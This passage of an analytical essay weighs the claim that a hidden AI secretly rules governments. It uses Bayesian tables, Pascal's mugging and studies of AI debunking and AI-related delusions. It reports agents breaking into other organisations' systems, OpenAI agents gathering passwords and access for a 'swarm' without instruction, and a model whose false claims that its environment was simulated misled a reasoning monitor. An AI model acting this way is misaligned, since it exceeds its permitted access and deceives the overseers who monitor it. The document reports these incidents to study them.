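The delay between the event and its discovery ranged from just over a week to about seven months. The AI in the running example would have had to avoid discovery for about seventeen months, in several governments at once. But the table understates the delays. If a model broke into something in January and nobody finds out until 2028, that case cannot be in the table yet, and some cases may never be discovered.

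Searching again by a different method is one way to estimate how many cases are missing. Anthropic did this with about 481 million transcripts. The search found the four known incidents again and nothing else as serious, which suggests that few such incidents remain in those records. It would not have detected an AI that could rewrite the transcripts. Claude also read the 9.2 million transcripts that the first stage of the search flagged, so someone who suspects Claude could fairly object that it was examining evidence about itself. That objection will have less force if METR, which is conducting an independent investigation with wide access to Anthropic's transcripts and staff, reaches the same result.

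A model can also mislead its monitors without trying to hide. Claude Mythos 5 kept writing that its surroundings were simulated, despite strong evidence that they were real. When Anthropic later tested a monitor that reads models' reasoning, the monitor treated this claim as true and would have missed the incident. Anthropic warned that improving monitoring gets harder as models advance, so a clean result from a future check may be weaker evidence than the same result today.

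The incidents make it easier to believe that an AI could act for months without its developers noticing, but they give much less support to the other conditions of hidden rule. If one AI were secretly in charge, investigators might expect some of the cases to lead back to the same system, or to a purpose unrelated to any test. Otherwise, they should expect separate models to misbehave while pursuing the tasks that people had set them. The Claude cases fit the second description. Anthropic found no goals beyond the assigned task, no cooperation between agents and no attempt by the agents to hide their actions.

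The OpenAI agents came closer to having aims of their own. Without any human telling them to, some stopped working on their tasks and collected passwords and access for what they called the "swarm". But they did not work together well enough to resemble a secret government. For example, one complained on the message board that another was blocking its work and ignoring requests to pause.

A believer can say that investigators catch only the clumsy AIs and that the one in charge is more careful. That may be true, so the intrusions are weak evidence for or against a careful AI. They do count slightly against the running example, because they led companies to add monitoring and OpenAI to lock away the model that was mainly responsible. An AI that had been steering those companies for a year would have had good reason to prevent such embarrassing incidents.

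Even a trace of an AI agent on a government website can be hard to interpret, and reading statistics there is much less than changing a minister's decision. Two days after the Australian announcement, Martin (2026), in *Doubts grow over claims OpenAI agent hacked Australian Medicare portal*, reported on a review of archived copies of the site. The review found that the site's code had directed visitors to an address that required no login, so the agent may have gone where the site sent it. Neither the government nor OpenAI had released the agent's activity logs, which could settle the matter.

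### How much each observation is worth

The table gives invented likelihood ratios for four things people have observed and three they have not. The last column shows how each ratio changes if someone adopts an excuse that makes the observation easier to explain. Believers would use the first four excuses, and sceptics would use the ones about a software fault and a criminal.

| Observation | Seen? | Probability if the running example is true | Probability if it is false | Likelihood ratio | Ratio with an excuse |
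|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rival AI companies make rapid progress | Yes | 40% | 95% | 0.42 | 0.95 (the AI gains from competition) |
| No unexplained gap has come to light in records of computing or money | Yes | 80% | 98% | 0.82 | 0.97 (people pay for what it needs) |
| Nobody has reported a shared lean towards an AI's aims | Yes | 85% | 95% | 0.89 | 0.99 (the lean is too slight to see) |
| The intrusions investigated so far do not lead back to one hidden AI | Yes | 90% | 95% | 0.95 | 1.00 (the ruling AI is more careful) |
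| Printed briefings differ from stored files in several ministries | No | 30% | 0.5% | 60 | 3 (a shared software fault) |
| Decisions fit an aim that somebody wrote down beforehand | No | 80% | 5% | 16 | 1.4 (somebody chose the aim afterwards) |
| Auditors find a powerful model that nobody admits to running | No | 20% | 0.2% | 100 | 10 (a criminal installed it) |

Multiplying the ratios for the four things already seen gives about 0.29, so together they would cut the odds to less than a third of their prior value. With all four excuses, the product is about 0.91, and the evidence hardly counts against the claim. But the claim with its excuses is much narrower than the original, so it should have a lower prior.

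Multiplying the ratios also assumes the observations are independent, and several are not. The clean records and the lack of a visible lean both depend on how well the AI hides. Suppose an AI that hides well enough to leave no gap in the records would never leave a visible lean either. The two observations together would then have a ratio of about 0.86, but multiplying their separate ratios gives 0.73.

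The progress of rival companies and the lack of a visible bias in events are also connected, because both depend on the AI's goals. An AI whose goal was as much AI development as possible would leave rivals alone, and people could easily mistake its influence for commercial enthusiasm.

The discoveries nobody has made yet could also be connected. A foreign intelligence service might both alter briefings and install a secret model to help. Investigators who found the altered briefings and then the model should therefore rule out human spies before multiplying 60 by 100.

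## How confident to be, and how to act on a small probability

How confident someone should be in the running example depends on their prior and on how strongly they think the evidence counts against the claim. The table updates the sceptical, middle and generous priors for hidden AI rule on what people have observed so far. The sceptical reader uses the full likelihood ratio of 0.29. The generous reader accepts every excuse that would protect the claim, which raises the ratio to 0.91. The middle reader thinks some of the observations overlap and uses 0.5. The last column shows the result if investigators then find printed briefings in several ministries that differ from the stored files, a discovery with a likelihood ratio of 60.

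| Reader | Prior | Likelihood ratio so far | Credence now | Credence after the discovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sceptical | 1 in 4 million | 0.29 | 1 in 14 million | 1 in 230,000 |
| Middling | 1 in 8,000 | 0.5 | 1 in 16,000 | 1 in 270 |
| Generous | 1 in 120 | 0.91 | about 1 in 130 | 31% |

The generous reader ends up about 100,000 times as confident as the sceptical one. Almost all of that gap comes from their priors, since their readings of the evidence differ by only a factor of three. Their largest single disagreement is about whether an AI able to steer several governments existed by mid-2025, to which the generous reader gives a 5% probability and the sceptic 0.1%. To settle their dispute, they would do better to argue about what AI could do in 2025 than about what anyone has found since.

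Even the generous reader should probably be less confident than this, since accepting all four excuses should also have lowered the prior.

Anyone unsure which reader to agree with can average the three answers, weighting each by how likely they think its assumptions are to be right. Equal weights give about 1 in 400, nearly all of it from the generous reader's answer. A weight of 5% on the generous answer and 95% on the middling one gives roughly 1 in 2,300. A probability of about that size seems reasonable for the running example, although nobody can measure the inputs well. The hidden-rule hypothesis in general deserves a somewhat higher probability, since it also covers AIs that took control later or by other means.

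### Why evidence pushes belief towards vagueness

People's claims about hidden AI rule often start out checkable but become impossible to check as the discussion goes on. This can happen even to someone who follows the rules of probability perfectly.

Suppose a person gives a 0.9% probability to the specific version of the hypothesis and 0.1% to the total-concealment version, in which the AI can fake anything. Investigators then examine briefings, accounts and computer logs, and everything matches. Compared with a world where no AI is in charge, this result is 20 times less likely under the specific version and equally likely under total concealment.

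| Possibility | Credence before | Relative probability of the evidence | Credence after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specific version | 0.9% | 1/20 | 0.045% |
| Total-concealment version | 0.1% | 1 | 0.101% |
| No hidden rule | 99% | 1 | 99.85% |

The person's total credence in hidden rule has fallen from 1% to about 0.15%. But the untestable version, in which the AI leaves no traces, now makes up about 69% of that total, up from 10%. After a second round of equally strong evidence, the untestable share would be about 98%, and the total would be barely above 0.1%.

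A believer who becomes vaguer is not necessarily being dishonest, but it is a mistake to become vaguer without becoming less confident. Suppose someone started at 1% for the whole claim, including 0.1% for the version in which the AI hides perfectly. If they respond to an investigation by saying "then it must be hiding perfectly", they should still give that version only about 0.1%, because the investigation ruled out other versions of the claim and hardly raised the probability of this one.

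A listener can check for this mistake by asking what probability the believer would have given the vaguer claim at the start. If the answer is much lower than their present confidence, they have transferred their confidence from one claim to another without any evidence for the second.

### Why the remainder should not be zero

Rounding the last 0.1% down to 0 would make later evidence irrelevant, because Bayes' theorem works by multiplication and a credence of exactly 0 stays at 0. The sceptical reader in the first table can still learn, because four independent discoveries as strong as the mismatched briefings would take that reader from 1 in 14 million to roughly even odds.

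A credence can also be too close to 0. *Pascal's Muggle* describes a shabby stranger who offers to save an unimaginable number of lives by magic for five dollars. Someone who had given the offer a small enough probability would still have to call it bogus even after the stranger snapped their fingers and made a giant silhouette appear.

This argument applies even to total concealment, although no evidence of it can turn up while it lasts. An AI that could fake everything could also decide to stop, announce itself and prove what it had done, and someone who had completely ruled out such an AI could not believe the proof.

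People can reject a claim without giving it a credence of 0. *When to Dismiss Conspiracy Theories Out of Hand* argues that ordinary people may reject many conspiracy theories because reliable sources contradict them, even when they cannot answer the theorists' arguments. One objection is that the sources would also deny a true theory if the cover-up were perfect, so their word proves nothing. The paper replies that you know the money in your wallet is not counterfeit, even though you would also think a good forgery was genuine.

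That seems right about the wallet, but mainly because good forgeries are rare and people have some idea how rare. The same answer works for a hidden AI only if such an AI was improbable to begin with. The paper is more helpful on which theories to investigate. Infinitely many theories fit any set of facts, so investigators examine only those that are plausible enough, not all that are logically possible.

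### Pascal's mugging

Any remaining probability above zero might still seem to require action, because a hidden AI could decide the future of everyone alive. The standard way to weigh such risks is to maximize expected utility, which means multiplying the value of each possible outcome of an action by its probability, adding up the results, and choosing the action with the highest total. Philosophers test this rule with a story about a robbery.

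*Pascal's mugging* (Bostrom, 2009) is a dialogue in which a mugger who has forgotten his gun asks the philosopher Blaise Pascal for his wallet, which contains 10 livres, and promises to bring back more money the next day. Pascal refuses. The mugger then says that he has magic powers from the Seventh Dimension and can grant any amount of happy life. Pascal gives this a probability of 1 in 10 quadrillion. The money is worth one happy day to him, so the mugger offers 1,000 quadrillion happy days. The expected value is 1,000 ÷ 10, or 100 happy days, in exchange for one. Pascal cannot find a flaw in the calculation and hands over his wallet.

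Yudkowsky's original *Pascal's Mugging* (2007) describes a threat to kill people in a simulation and explains why the problem is hard to escape. A few symbols can express a number far larger than the number of atoms in the universe, so the stakes of a threat can grow much faster than its probability shrinks.

A stranger tells you that a secret AI runs the world and will give a billion people perfect lives if you send the stranger £100. You cannot show that this is false, and you have already agreed not to give it a probability of zero.

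One reply, which Monton defends in *How to Avoid Maximizing Expected Utility*, is to treat very small probabilities as zero when making decisions, however much is at stake. Monton argues that people who don't will probably end up poor and get nothing in return. This rule would let Pascal refuse the mugger, but it is hard to say where the cut-off should be. Any ordinary risk can also be divided into tiny ones. The chance that the mugger hits Pascal in one particular quadrillionth of a second is minute, and if Pascal ignored every such chance, he would see no reason to step back when he should.

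Beckstead and Thomas argue in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values* that every general policy for handling small probabilities has a drawback. A reckless policy gives up a near-certain good for a tiny chance of a vast one. A timid policy sometimes refuses an enormous gain because it would slightly lower the chance of getting anything. Avoiding both means accepting inconsistent preferences, such as preferring A to B and B to C but not A to C.

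Another reply makes the probability fall as the promise grows. Hiller and Hasan (2023), in *How to Save Pascal (and Ourselves) From the Mugger*, continue the dialogue and let Pascal try this. He says that the chance of receiving *x* days of bliss is:

1 ÷ [10^6 × (*x* + 1,000)]

The expected gain is then less than a millionth of a day, however large *x* is. But the mugger brings in his boss, who claims that 2^*x* other muggers are silently making the same promise, so the total becomes infinite again. Pascal can choose a steeper formula, but the mugger points out that Pascal is only choosing it to keep his wallet.

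Hiller and Hasan prefer a different answer, which they call "many muggers". For each far-fetched way that Pascal might gain by paying, there is an equally far-fetched way that he might gain by refusing. Perhaps a second visitor from the Seventh Dimension rewards people who keep their wallets. The mugger tricks Pascal into considering only one of these possibilities, but they cancel out once he considers both.

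Yudkowsky had doubted that they would cancel exactly, and with stakes this large even a tiny difference would decide the matter. A commenter on the 2007 post suggested that the difference might come from the mugger's promise, which is some evidence because people keep their word more often than chance would predict. Hiller and Hasan reply that the promise comes with a request for the wallet, which makes the mugger's powers less likely, since anyone who had them would hardly need 10 livres.

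*Planning for Pascal's Mugging* (Russell, 2022) gives another reason to distrust the calculation. In it, a friend advises Pascal to allow for mistakes about his own expected utilities. If the true chance were a hundred times lower than Pascal's guess, the whole surplus would vanish, and nobody can estimate to within a factor of a hundred the chance that a visitor from the Seventh Dimension is honest.

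The cancelling argument seems the best guide to the total-concealment version. A credence of 0.1% is much larger than Pascal's tiny one, and people sensibly insure their houses against fires that are no more likely than 0.1%. The reason to leave an all-deceiving AI out of one's plans is that, without any evidence about its aims, every action is as likely to help it as to hinder it. If you stopped voting, that might frustrate the AI or be exactly what it wanted, and a protest against data centres might be its idea.

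In the running example, by contrast, comparing briefings with stored files does more good if an AI has altered them than if none has, and no opposing consideration offsets that difference. So a small probability can be a reason to check, provided that checking could find something.

### When an investigation is worth its cost

A person can think a claim is almost certainly false and still support an investigation to test it. The decision depends on how much time and money the investigation would take and what else investigators might find.

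Suppose, using invented figures, that an audit of government briefings costs £2 million and has a 60% chance of catching any serious tampering. Suppose also that there is a 5% chance of an ordinary problem, such as a dishonest official, a foreign spy or a faulty AI tool that distorts its summaries, and that catching it early would save £100 million. The expected benefit is 0.05 × 0.6 × £100 million, or £3 million, which is more than the audit costs even if the chance of a hidden AI ruler is zero.

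If exposing the AI would be worth £10 billion, then at the middling reader's credence of 1 in 16,000, the chance of exposing it adds £375,000 to the audit's expected value. That is useful, but would not pay for the audit on its own. Someone could raise the £10 billion until it did. This would be less of a trick than the mugger's offer, because the audit really could expose such an AI, but the argument would depend on a number that the person making it could set at will. The problems that the audit will probably find are a more persuasive reason to do it.

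Reporting systems for AI incidents work in the same way. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs a public monitor of harms and hazards involving AI. In February 2026 it recorded a Danish study of chatbots and mental illness under the heading *AI Chatbots Linked to Worsening Mental Health Symptoms in Vulnerable Patients*. A system that collects such reports can also collect reports of a model altering official documents. The companies that searched their records in 2026 and found models breaking into other organisations' computers did not need to believe that an AI secretly controlled events to start looking.

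None of this supports spending money to investigate the version of the claim in which the AI can hide all evidence of its control. An audit of an AI that can fake anything would find nothing, so the audit's expected benefit is zero however likely we think such an AI is.

### Checks on one's own belief

Someone who suspects that an AI secretly controls events may start to treat all counter-evidence as the plotters' work, a habit called self-insulation. They can guard against this by writing a few things down before looking at the evidence.

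The most important thing for someone who thinks an AI might already secretly control events to write down is what would lower their credence, and by how much. "I am at 1%, and if the briefings match in five ministries I will go down to 0.2%" is better than "I would be less sure if the briefings matched", because it is harder to forget. A sceptic should write down what would raise their credence. If they cannot think of anything, they may have given the claim a probability of 0 without noticing.

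The believer should also state in advance how they think the AI hides the evidence. If they think it restores the original files but cannot reach paper copies, they should say so before anyone opens the filing cabinets. They may change their mind about the AI's methods later, but their original claim then counts as a failed prediction.

Anyone weighing the claim should also count the predictions that fail, because successes are easier to remember. Suppose someone predicts 20 surprising decisions that the AI will bring about, and three of them happen. Each had a 50% chance of happening if the AI were in control and a 15% chance if it were not, so three successes is the number to expect without any AI involvement. Someone who counted only the successes would multiply the odds that the AI is in control by about 37, but after counting all 20 predictions they should divide those odds by more than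 200.

### Asking an AI about it

People find it hard to check their own beliefs, and an outside challenge can help. The best-known evidence comes from experiments in which an AI challenged people's beliefs.

*Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2024) found that conversations with GPT-4 Turbo reduced belief in conspiracy theories by 20%. The model used facts to address each participant's own reasons for believing, while a control group talked to it about something unrelated. The drop was still there two months later. According to Scimex's *EXPERT REACTION*, a professional fact-checker rated 99.2% of the model's checked claims true and none false. Nieman Lab's *An AI chatbot helped Americans who believe in conspiracy theories* (2024) reported that the method worked even on people who strongly distrusted AI.

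*Science* later attached an expression of concern to the paper. Phelan, in *Editorial Expression of Concern on 2024 Research Article*, explains that the screening rules described in the paper did not match those used in the published analysis. The researchers told Retraction Watch that a reanalysis upheld the findings. Costello and colleagues' corrected data record, from September 2026, covers 2,044 believers and shows about the same reduction.

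Researchers have since tested why conversations with an AI reduce belief in conspiracy theories. Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026), in *Just the Facts*, removed one feature at a time in two studies with 2,193 participants. The effect survived when they told people the AI would try to change their minds, presented the conversation as a debate, halved the length of the AI's answers, or replaced the conversation with a single message. It shrank substantially only when they told the AI to persuade without facts or arguments. In *Dialogues with Large Language Models reduce conspiracy beliefs*, an experiment with 955 people, the AI still reduced belief when participants thought it was human. Costello, Rabb and colleagues (2026) have also applied the method to conspiracy theories about events still unfolding.

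AI can also strengthen belief in conspiracy theories. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) asked people to name a theory they were unsure about and randomly assigned the AI to argue for or against it. With a version of GPT-4o whose safeguards they had removed, belief rose by 13.6 points out of 100 when the AI argued for the theory and fell by 12.1 when it argued against. The ordinary version of GPT-4o was about as persuasive in both directions. Participants also rated the AI's arguments more highly when it promoted the theory. A follow-up conversation correcting the false claims more than reversed the increase in belief, and the newer model GPT-5.2 almost always refused to promote a conspiracy.

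If a chatbot denies that an AI secretly controls events, its denial is practically no evidence either way. If there is no such AI, the chatbot will almost certainly say no. If there is one, the chatbot will also say no, either because the AI controls it or because it has no information about the AI. The denial is about equally likely whether or not such an AI exists, so the likelihood ratio is about 1.

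An AI's confession that it secretly controls events is weak evidence that it does. A chatbot may confess because a user has pressed it to, while an AI that wanted to stay hidden would avoid confessing, so a confession might count slightly against the claim. A confession would be more useful if it included details that investigators could check, such as the date on which the AI altered a particular briefing.

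Facts from an AI can still be useful when people can confirm them elsewhere. *Just the Facts* suggests that the evidence is mostly what changes people's minds, and that a person with equally good evidence might be as persuasive. But checking each fact may not be enough, because an AI can choose which facts to mention. When Costello, Pelrine and colleagues told the model to use only accurate arguments, its power to promote conspiracies fell by about two-thirds, yet belief still rose by 4.6 points, mostly in theories that were false. Someone who suspects AI of hiding the truth should get part of the evidence from people and paper records, and let those people decide what is relevant.

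### Delusions involving AI

For a few people, the idea that an AI controls events is part of a serious illness. Doctors have recorded similar beliefs since at least 1810, when one described James Tilly Matthews, who thought a machine called an "air loom" was controlling him with magnetically charged gases. *Technology-Themed Persecutory and Related Presentations of Delusions in the Digital Age* (Bokhari, Osman and colleagues, 2026) traces such delusions through radio, television and the internet to recent patients who believe an AI is directing events in their lives. In one American programme, technology featured in the delusions of 104 out of 201 patients between 2016 and 2024, and the odds of this rose by about 15% a year.

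Chatbots may also make some delusions worse. Bergson, Vassall and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Artificial Intelligence Psychosis in a Large Medical Setting*, searched the records of 215,712 patients at an American medical centre. They found 28 whose psychosis had worsened with chatbot use, 17 of them in their first episode. In 18 cases the chatbot seemed to have amplified existing symptoms, and in six it had become the subject of the delusion. Another 28 patients had delusions involving AI but no recorded chatbot use. They sorted the cases by the AI's role, so the figures do not show how many patients thought an AI controlled anything.

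Researchers in Denmark screened the records of nearly 54,000 psychiatric patients (Fortune, 2026). Aarhus University's *New research* reports that chatbot use seemed to have harmed 38 of them, most often through delusions, suicidal thoughts or eating disorders.

Both studies were limited to what doctors had written down, and neither can prove that chatbots caused the harm. Olisaeloka, Nunez and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence (AI) psychosis*, propose that the danger comes from vulnerable users meeting systems that flatter them and invent facts. Shah and Morrin (2026), in the case report *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot*, describe a man in his thirties whose chatbot supported his delusions and contradicted medical advice.

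Most people who believe a conspiracy theory are not ill. *Are conspiracy theorists psychotic?* notes that people with paranoid delusions usually hold their belief alone and think they are the only target. Conspiracy theorists usually share their belief with others and think the plot affects everyone. *Is it pathological to believe conspiracy theories?* adds that such beliefs do not typically cause distress and can strengthen friendships. In *Sub-Category Generalism About Conspiracy Theories*, Noordhof (2025) thinks that believers can be at least as irrational as people with delusions, but does not conclude that they are sick. *Conspiracy Beliefs and Monothematic Delusions* argues that neither kind of belief generally comes from a disordered way of forming beliefs.

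Bokhari and colleagues advise clinicians to pay more attention to how fixed a belief is, how much of a person's life it occupies and how much distress it causes than to how strange it sounds. Wondering whether an AI influences budgets is a political question, but someone who cannot sleep because they believe an AI is sending them messages through song titles needs help from a person and should not rely on a chatbot for it.

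Testing a belief can be part of treatment. In a 2005 case, a patient with a delusion about the internet used the internet with a clinician to test the belief's predictions, which failed.

### When the label silences warnings

People who are afraid of encouraging conspiracy theories about AI can end up dismissing any worry about AI as one. *Don't let reasonable fear about AI's harms slip into another form of conspiracy theories* (Dow 2026, The Skeptic) describes both dangers. Dow, who studies belief in conspiracy theories, thinks AI attracts them because it makes people uncertain, insecure and eager to find others who feel the same. It is reasonable to suspect AI companies of withholding information, but it goes much further to claim that they are building AI in order to destroy jobs and make everyone depend on government payments.

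Dow's example of the opposite danger is President Trump, who called warnings about rogue AI a "hoax" and efforts to restrict AI and data centres a "sick conspiracy" that would benefit China. Trump alleged this plot without evidence and used the allegation to avoid answering the warnings.

The warnings that Trump dismissed are mostly about what AI might do, and people can test many of them without supposing that an AI is already in charge. But these warnings are easy to confuse with claims that an AI already secretly controls events, and the confusion could do harm. An official who notices that a stored briefing does not match the printed one may say nothing for fear of sounding like someone who believes those claims. The most likely explanation for the mismatch is a clerk's mistake, and the next most likely is probably a person with something to hide. A colleague who hears the report can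 ask to see both copies without first deciding whether it is a conspiracy theory.
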